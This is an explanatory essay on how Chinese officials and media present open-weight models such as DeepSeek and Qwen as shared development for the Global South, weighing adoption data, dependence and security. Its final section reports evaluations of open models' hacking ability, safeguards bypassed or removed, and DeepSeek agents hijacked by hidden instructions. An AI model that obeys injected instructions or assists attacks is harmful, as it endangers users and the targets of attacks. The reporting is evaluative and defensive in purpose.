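# China's presentation of open-weight AI models as shared development

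## What open-weight models are and what the Chinese documents say about them

Open-weight models are artificial intelligence systems whose developers have published their weights, the numbers the systems learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Many of the best known come from Chinese companies, especially the start-up DeepSeek and the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series. Chinese officials and state media present these free releases as a way of sharing AI's benefits with the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, a group in which China includes itself. In this view, a country that could not build or afford such a system can adapt a Chinese one. Critics, many of them in the United States, see the releases as a security risk because developers cannot withdraw weights once they are published.

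China's government set out its general position on AI in a series of diplomatic texts beginning in October 2023. Those texts are less clearly connected to DeepSeek and Qwen than later commentary suggests.

### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model generates text by computing which fragment is likely to come next, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The computation passes through a series of layers. In simplified form, each layer computes f(Wx + b), where x is a list of numbers representing the text so far, W is a table of numbers, b is another list and f is a fixed function. The result is the input for the next layer. The entries of W and b are the weights, which start out random. In training, the developer runs the model on text, measures how far its predictions are from what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Doing this across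 trillions of fragments takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money. The result is a file of numbers, hundreds of billions of them in a large model. The shared-development claim depends on the fact that this file is expensive to produce but can be copied at almost no cost.

Someone who downloads the file can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means briefly continuing its training on a smaller body of text, for instance in a local language. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) adds that users with strict privacy requirements can keep their data on a local server. The downloaded copy keeps working if the developer raises its prices or closes down.

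Developers of open-weight models usually still keep their training data and training code private, so a downloader cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what it was trained on. Users don't have to pay to train the model, but they do have to pay to run it, and large models need a lot of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with 600 billion weights needs 600 gigabytes for the weights alone, dozens of times what an ordinary laptop has.

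A closed model, by contrast, stays on its developer's computers. Users send requests and get answers, and the developer can monitor the requests, charge for them, refuse them, or cut off a customer or a whole country.

"Open source" is an older term from software. Source code is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it, with a licence to use and change it, can rebuild the program. Weights are not source code in this sense, because no programmer wrote them and nobody can regenerate them without the data and code used to produce them. Strictly, an open-source AI system would include everything needed to study, modify and rebuild it. Few well-known models meet that standard, and people now use the term more loosely. People's Daily Online says that for AI models it "primarily refers to 'open weights'". Chen (2026), in *乌镇新声*, a report for the news site Zhejiang Online, defines it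 as publishing code and model weights. European law also uses a looser definition. According to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, the EU's exemption for open-source models requires the provider to publish the weights and architecture under a licence that allows use and modification without monetisation. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, acknowledges that people disagree considerably about the definition. Chinese official texts use one word, *kaiyuan* (开源), for all of this, and readers have to infer from context whether it covers software, models or a general spirit of cooperation.

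### DeepSeek and Qwen

Alibaba released its first open Qwen model, with seven billion weights, in August 2023. Alibaba's own licence let companies use the model commercially but required those with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission. Alibaba later moved most of the series to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work, and released the Qwen3 generation under it in April 2025. By November 2026 the series included more than 470 open models, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a service, without releasing its weights.

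DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou like Alibaba, became famous in January 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that combined strong performance with low cost. The company published the weights under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Its stated motives have little to do with development aid. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek research engineer, told the Wuzhen audience that the reason for open source was "to bring artificial general intelligence closer, faster", and that those who embrace it benefit themselves. At the same event, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke of "advancing shared well-being", which is much closer to the government's language.

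### The 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent it to the secretary-general with a covering letter, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), and asked for it to be circulated to the General Assembly's members as an official document. The initiative consists of a preamble and eleven paragraphs of suggestions on subjects from military use to privacy.

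The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions open source once. Its fourth suggestion calls on countries to share their knowledge of AI and give the public access to the technologies "under open-source terms". Just before this, it asserts that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Just after, it opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", along with "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier, so it is natural to read the passage as a complaint about those restrictions, though it names no country. On this reading, the call for open source is part of an argument against excluding countries, including China, from AI development.

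The last of the eleven paragraphs is about developing countries. In it, China asks for a larger voice for them in AI governance and for assistance "to bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity". The paragraph does not mention open source. A reader can easily connect it to the passage on open source, since equal rights to develop AI mean little to a country with nothing to start from, but the document does not make that connection explicit.

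The Initiative's fifth suggestion is in some tension with its fourth. The fifth calls for AI technologies "that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". A developer can do much of this with a closed model, but little of it once the weights are on other people's machines. The Initiative does not say which aim should take priority.

### From capacity building to the 2025 Action Plan

In 2024 China turned its AI diplomacy to capacity building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. In July the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. In September China issued its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. According to Global Times (2025), the plan covered infrastructure, industry, training, data management and security governance.

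A longer document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. It has thirteen articles and opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists define a public good as something that is hard to exclude anyone from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Published weights come close to meeting this definition, but the data centres and chips that the plan also covers do not. The official English is also firmer than the Chinese, which the newsletter Sinocism translates as saying that AI "can also serve as" such a good.

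Three of the articles bear on open models and developing countries.

Article 4 covers infrastructure (clean power, networks, computing power and data centres). It contains the plan's most direct commitment to poorer countries, to "assist the Global South in truly accessing and utilizing AI". The means it lists are physical and do not include open source or models.

Article 5 calls for "cross-border open-source communities" and "secure, reliable open-source platforms" to lower the threshold for innovation, avoid duplicated investment and make AI services more accessible. It also calls for a compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Its examples of what to share are "technical documentation and API documentation". An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another, and makers of closed models routinely publish API documentation because customers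 need it. The article ends with a call to "enable the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The plan doesn't define "sensitive" or set a procedure for deciding what counts, so each government can decide for itself and could withhold its strongest models as sensitive while still acting within the text. This is relevant to the controls that China proposed in October 2026.

Article 12 returns to capacity building, asking "leading countries in AI" to help developing ones through joint laboratories, training programmes, shared datasets, infrastructure and mutual recognition of safety tests. The list does not include free models, although they would have been an obvious addition.

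Article 5, on open source, goes further than the 2023 Initiative because lower thresholds and wider access are close to the promise of shared development. But it doesn't mention the Global South; the promises to those countries are in articles 4 and 12.

### The speeches and institutions of 2026

Xi gave the keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference on 17 July, the first time he had attended in person. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four observations about AI governance. In the first, on innovation and growth, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, on risk, he objected to stretching the idea of national security too far. In the fourth, he called for help with capacity building in the Global South, to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". The phrase implies a comparison with earlier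 technological revolutions, in which many of today's developing countries were colonies or bystanders, though Xi did not draw it explicitly.

Xi pledged that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. The pledges did not include a language model. Xi also described China as "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". His examples were diplomatic efforts that followed the 2023 Initiative: the UN resolution, the capacity-building plan, a cooperation initiative and a new international organisation. He did not cite Qwen or DeepSeek among them.

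The new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries had signed its founding agreement the day before. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance on AI, and nothing in the ministry's summary concerns open models. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. No EU member state signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, which brought the total to 37.

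In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of outside specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto Chinese technology. She sees it as a bet that a Shanghai institution will attract countries that are priced out of the best American models and tired of following rules they had no part in writing. She thinks the offer is better than most of China's earlier attempts at such bodies, but wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success. She also finds Xi's endorsement of open source notable because observers had been speculating that Chinese firms would soon stop publishing their models.

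Two months later, Xi turned open source from a general principle into a proposal. At the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes China, India, Russia and Brazil, he put forward five initiatives, the first for "open source and inclusive AI". In *Cementing the Foundation for BRICS Cooperation*, Xi (2026) said China would "be a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community" and support cooperation in developing and applying large language models. This was finally a speech to the Global South that mentioned open source and AI models together. What China would build is unclear. The official English has "community", but the Chinese in Caixin's *习近平就推进“大金砖合作”提出人工智能开源普惠等五项倡议* (2026) is *zhuanqu* (专区), a dedicated zone or section, which Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translated as "zone". A zone could be just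 a page for BRICS members on an existing download site.

The summit's joint declaration did not mention the proposal, and Stan concluded, probably too quickly, that the pitch "did not carry the room". The leaders adopted the declaration on Saturday 12 September, as Zhang (2026) reported in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, and Xi made his offer the next day. China may have tried and failed to get the idea into the text, or it may have kept the announcement for Xi. The dates are consistent with both explanations. The omission shows only that the community is so far a Chinese offer, which the other members have not collectively endorsed.

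### How the models came into the argument

The 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and Xi's July 2026 speech name no companies and do not mention model weights. The Initiative came out fifteen months before DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba had published its first Qwen model when the Initiative came out, but few people outside the field had heard of it. The missing company names prove little, since governments seldom advertise firms in diplomatic texts. The omission of weights matters more, because publishing them is a specific and irreversible act, and none of the three texts commits China or anyone else to it.

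Others made the connection, most of them after R1. On the day the Action Plan appeared, half a year after R1, Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that the Global South in particular should benefit from AI and that China would take a more open approach to sharing "open-source AI technologies and products", according to the Indian news agency ANI. The plan itself does not offer products. A day later Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University, told Global Times that the plan covered the "open source of the domestic ecosystem", which suggests Chinese firms' output, whereas article 5 mentions only communities and platforms. The following month a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily treated the plan's commitment to the Global South as the foundation for all its practical measures, including article 5, a link that the articles themselves do not make.

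In July 2026, on the day of Xi's keynote, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued an eight-part AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. The financial news site Wallstreetcn printed it in full in *国家发改委发布《人工智能合作发展行动计划》，推动智能算力普惠、开源生态共享*. The third part, on sharing the open-source ecosystem, provides for sharing general-purpose large models and for supporting all countries in "localised innovation" built on open-source models. Nearly three years after the Initiative, a government document thus included models in the shared-development framing. However, the plan's explicit promises to developing countries are in other parts, on computing services and on digital skills, and it again mentions neither weights nor company names. A speaker quoted in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) promised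 more bluntly that China would "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world".

*China vows to make AI a driver for shared prosperity* (2026), from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, listed "open-source models" first among the ways China was making AI more accessible, just before describing Xi's speech. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai listed "open-source model provisioning" among the public goods that China supplies in line with the 2025 Action Plan. But no part of the plan, including article 5, mentions providing models.

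By November 2026, Chinese documents routinely associated open models with shared development. That month, the World Internet Conference, a yearly government-backed gathering in Wuzhen, had open source as its theme, and Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) described an exhibition of DeepSeek and Qwen as "openness in action", a few paragraphs below the premier's promise of "technology transfer and knowledge sharing". The summit also issued an eighteen-point initiative on open AI, which, according to Chen, uses "openness" more broadly than the technical sense of open source. Three weeks later, People's Daily Online published the article that explains weights to general readers. It credits open-source models with enabling "developing countries to access frontier capabilities at low cost".

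## Whether open models benefit developing countries

Xinhua, China's state news agency, sets out the argument for shared development in its commentary *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (29 August 2026). It argues that some American technology giants keep their models closed and put up technological barriers to protect their monopolies, while Chinese companies publish theirs, which lowers the cost of entry for developers in poorer countries. Xinhua says these developers can adapt a published model to local needs and keep control of their data, which it compares to owning a house instead of renting a room in somebody else's. It concludes that open models help to close the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without.

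People outside China make a similar argument. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that most countries lack the chips and data centres to train an advanced model, and that training courses and national strategies cannot make up for this. Their institutions can run limited models on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign provider. With open weights, someone else has already paid for the training, so these countries can get around part of the hardware barrier. Gomes also cites an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in which Quansah argued that DeepSeek-R1 had weakened the assumption that only rich countries and large multinationals would have advanced AI.

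This version of the case is stronger than Xinhua's because it compares open weights with what these countries would otherwise have. It would also apply to open models from Google or Meta if they were as good as the Chinese ones.

### The companies' own reasons

The companies that publish the weights mostly talk about things other than helping developing countries. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, since competitors would catch up with a closed company anyway, and that its lasting advantage was its team. In his view, engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and publishing earns the company respect. He also wanted China to have a technical community at the frontier, partly because Chinese chip makers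 were struggling without one.

Liang came closest to the language of development when he said that AI should be "accessible and affordable to everyone", but he was explaining a price cut and did not mention poorer countries. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that two years later he pledged to investors, in at least one meeting, to keep developing open models while pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work.

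Alibaba's chairman has spoken of shared well-being, but Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and companies that adopt Qwen need computers to run it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with heads of Chinese AI labs in Shanghai in July 2026. They said the government was not pressing them to close their models, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business matter. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs increasingly depend on revenue from abroad, and free weights help them find customers there. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this kind of behaviour "strategic market openness" and thinks it could still bring technology and skills to the firms that use the models.

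The Chinese government also has strategic reasons for promoting open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese policy documents consistently connect openness with a larger developer community, common standards and less reliance on foreign technology.

The shared-development case can hold even if companies release open models for commercial reasons. Mobile phone companies expanded across Africa to make money, and their customers still benefited. The motives matter more for how long the benefit will last, because a company that publishes weights to win customers has a reason to stop publishing once it has won them.

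### Concentration and the cost of running a free model

Xinhua is right that a few companies and countries dominate advanced AI, but it leaves out that China is one of them. Gomes cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud facilities with GPUs, the chips that train and run large models. China and the United States together had 49 of these facilities, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%.

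The licences for DeepSeek-R1 and most Qwen models are free, but operators still have to pay for the machines that run them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so at one byte each it needs 671 gigabytes of fast memory. A common type of data-centre accelerator, a chip built for this work, holds 80 gigabytes. An operator therefore needs at least nine of them for the weights alone, and more memory for the text that users send. Newer accelerators hold more, so an operator needs fewer of them.

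Engineers can shrink a model by rounding its weights so that each takes half a byte, which usually lowers its quality somewhat. A Qwen model with eight billion weights then takes up only about four gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory for weights | 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model | 8 billion | 0.5 | 4 GB | none (laptop) |
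| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1 | 2,400 GB | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1 | 2,800 GB | 35 |

In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents this generation of models as a source of affordable tools for less developed nations. Kimi K3, like other models of its type, uses only a fraction of its weights for each piece of text, which saves time and electricity. The machine must still hold all of the weights, however, and few institutions in those nations have 35 spare accelerators.

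A university or ministry without such machines can rent access to a large open model. Anyone may host the weights, so hosts have to compete on price, which can benefit even people who never download a model. When DeepSeek released V2 in 2024, it charged about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and its larger Chinese competitors cut their prices in response. If the host is abroad, however, users' data go abroad too. Xinhua promises developing countries both good, cheap models and control over their data, but a country without data centres often has to choose between a strong model on someone else's computers and a weaker one on its own.

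### Adaptation in practice

The best-documented example of local adaptation is SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a government-backed programme. AI Singapore built earlier versions on American open models from Meta and Google, then chose Qwen for its latest regional model. Because someone else had paid to train the general model, the team could spend its own resources on the languages that model handled poorly. A company that kept its weights private could have prevented this or charged for it. Developers in Indonesia or Vietnam can use the result, but SEA-LION is weak evidence that a poor country could do the same work, because Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and has skilled engineers and plenty of computing power.

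Guangming Online also cites Malaysia, which announced in 2025 that its "sovereign AI ecosystem" would run on DeepSeek. The article gives no figures for what Malaysians have since built or used.

Xinhua's main example fits the argument less well. MAZU, the Chinese weather-warning system, serves meteorological offices in more than 40 countries, and seven countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Solomon Islands, have customised versions. It may be very useful to them, but most of these offices use MAZU through the cloud, and Xinhua does not say that anyone has published its weights. As Xinhua describes it, MAZU is technical assistance that China could provide just as well with a closed model.

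### What the adoption figures measure

Chinese state media often measure the spread of open models by downloads. Xinhua puts total downloads of Chinese models above 10 billion, and Guangming Online reports that over the past year these models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted Hugging Face downloads more strictly, allowing one download per user per day and excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its rankings also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Most of the rest went to individuals and international online groups, many of which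 repackage other people's models. The 41% figure covers a later period and may use a different method, so the two figures do not show that China's share more than doubled.

Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads of models from all countries over five years, less than a quarter of Xinhua's total for Chinese models alone. Xinhua's total covers a different year and other websites, but a difference this large suggests that Xinhua's total includes many repeated or automatic downloads.

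Even careful download counts classify models by the nationality of their developers and don't show where the people downloading them live. They also don't measure how many people use a model. A telephone company in Kenya could download Qwen once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test in California could download the same file every night and serve no one. Xinhua also notes that the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were all Chinese in July 2026. Longpre and colleagues had considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because its user base is limited and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere.

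In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) measured use directly, at least among scientists. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles and trained software to separate the models researchers had used from those they only mentioned. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative because the researchers had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family. Chinese models, mostly Qwen, accounted for 61% of those open-weight choices.

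The Chinese models were much more popular in China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that papers with a lead or senior author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use open models from elsewhere, so a general preference for openness does not explain the difference. However, Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, possibly because engagement is a looser measure than use.

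Use outside China is also growing, with the share rising from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2%. But Dunivin puts all papers without a link to China in one group, so Germany and Ghana are counted together, and gives no separate figure for developing countries. Dunivin could also identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### DeepSeek in Africa and elsewhere

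Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) provides better evidence on developing countries. It estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that its usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to several factors: DeepSeek's chatbot is free and does not require a credit card, American services are restricted in some of these countries, and DeepSeek and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei promoted it in Africa through partnerships. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reports that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei.

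These reasons have more to do with a free service than with open weights. Someone in Lagos who uses the DeepSeek chatbot sends questions to DeepSeek's computers, just as a ChatGPT user sends them to OpenAI's. That person benefits from useful, free AI but doesn't get control over their data or a model they can adapt. DeepSeek could offer the same chatbot without publishing the model's weights. The same applies to the DeepSeek app, which became the most downloaded app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025).

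Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymous usage data from its own products, adjusted for the devices people use, internet access and population. This method would probably miss a hospital in Nairobi that runs Qwen on its own server, which is the kind of use that the shared-development argument predicts. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has banned its staff from using it, but here it credits DeepSeek with reaching people whom American firms had neglected.

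The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, measured website visits instead. Its researchers tracked traffic from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services, according to Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026). RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* reports that the Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in two months, mostly because of DeepSeek. The gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. Much of the increase did not last, however. By August 2025 the American services had about 93% of visits, leaving at most 7% for the Chinese ones. Like Microsoft's method, this one does not count the use of models that people run themselves.

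### Whether the gap is narrowing

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is growing in Microsoft's figures, which suggests that open models are not yet closing it. In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, against 13.1% in the Global South. In the second half the figures were 24.7% and 14.1%, so the gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. According to iAfrica, it widened again in early 2026, when use in the North reached 27.5%. Use was 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya, and below 8% in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia.

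In relative terms, the gap between North and South hardly changed in 2025. AI use grew by about 8% in both groups between the two halves of the year and remained about 1.75 times as high in the North as in the South. Neither the relative nor the absolute gap shows what would have happened without DeepSeek and Qwen, and the gap might have widened faster without them. Still, the data do not support the claim that open models have narrowed it so far.

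One likely reason is that the price of a model is only one of several obstacles. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's method, found a strong correlation between AI use and national income. It also found considerable use among people in poorer countries who were already online. This suggests that many others would use AI if they had an internet connection, which free weights do not provide.

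AI use also depends on how well models handle local languages. Microsoft attributes part of a sharp rise in AI use in South Korea to OpenAI's models becoming much better at Korean. Those models were closed, so a country does not always need open weights to get AI that works in its language. But South Korea is a rich market that OpenAI had good reason to serve. Smaller and poorer language communities may have to adapt models themselves, which requires weights they can modify.

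### Dependence on Chinese technology

American analysts worry that countries which adopt China's open models will come to depend on China. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology and infrastructure, and calls for the United States to support open models of its own. A government might build its public services on Qwen, train its staff to maintain them and rent Chinese cloud computing to run them. Each step would make it more expensive to switch to another supplier. The government would also take on whatever Qwen's developers built into the model, including political censorship.

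Graylin, who reported from the Shanghai conference, thinks the same question applies to WAICO, the new international organisation. Critics expect it to set standards and lock in dependence, while others expect it to provide training and computing power that poorer countries have asked for. Graylin agrees with the critics about China's intentions but thinks the others are right about what the organisation offers.

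The main reply is that nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so a ministry that has Qwen on its own server can keep using it whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides. Developers can also change suppliers. AI Singapore moved SEA-LION from American models to Qwen and could move it back. It would have to repeat much of the training and testing, but could reuse the local-language texts it had collected.

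This is a good reply for the existing file but not for the next version, and an AI model goes out of date within a year or two. A country that relies on Chinese developers for new models would suffer if they kept their best ones closed. Gomes adds that being able to run someone else's model does not teach a country to train one. Dunivin concludes that in science, the move from GPT to Qwen and DeepSeek means that dependence is "distributed rather than dissolved". Two foreign suppliers are still better than one, especially when one of them has already provided a working copy. But people who use DeepSeek only through its own chatbot, as many of its African users do, have no such copy, and DeepSeek could cut off their access at any time.

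## The security case against publishing weights, and China's reply

Nobody can take back a downloaded model, whether the user is a ministry in Nairobi or a criminal. Western critics make two security arguments about open weights and often conflate them. The first is that no developer, Chinese or American, should publish the weights of a model that can help with serious attacks. The second applies only to Chinese models, which critics describe as censored, insecure, possibly sabotaged and partly copied from American ones. The two arguments support opposing policies, because people who fear open weights want fewer open models, while people who fear China often want more American ones.

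### Why developers cannot undo a release

The developer of a closed model can monitor and refuse requests, repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these abilities, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

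Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). *Beyond the Binary*, the paper that gives this example, also cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it. A team adapting a model to a local language could do this without noticing.

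The security case depends on how much harm open models can do. Most of the public evidence concerns hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to repair their systems before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

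### How well the newest open models can hack

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

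The second test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The evaluators give the model a way in, and it has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

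The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 also succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

Kimi K3's lag behind the American models is less reassuring than it looks, because the evaluators had switched off safeguards that are on in the American models' public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal would therefore be choosing between a weaker model that will attempt the attacks and a stronger one that may refuse and whose developer monitors its use.

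Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went further and could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview had first shown this ability five months earlier, and the company had given access only to selected defenders. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

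Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3's cyber abilities six to seven months behind those of the best closed models.

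There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, though they warned against waiting for it. A possible case came in the autumn of 2026, when someone broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It isn't clear whether the attacker could have broken in without DeepSeek. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same software flaws without the most advanced models.

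The claim that release is irreversible is correct. But Özcan and colleagues found no generally accepted standard for deciding how capable a model must be before its release is too dangerous.

### Concerns about Chinese models in particular

The best-known test of Chinese models is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. NIST is the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported large differences in security:

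- Agents, which are models that take actions such as sending email, can be hijacked by instructions hidden in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow such instructions.
- With a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
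- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Hijacking is the most worrying of these for developing countries, because it harms honest users. A ministry that built an email assistant on DeepSeek's model would have been easier to attack. The 94% figure matters less for open weights, since a determined attacker could also remove the safeguards from an American open model.

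The evaluation was also part of a political contest. In his AI Action Plan, Donald Trump had ordered CAISI to study Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said when the results were released that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights, but NIST's summary does not report its results separately from those of the closed models. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summary how much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's choices and how much is typical of open models.

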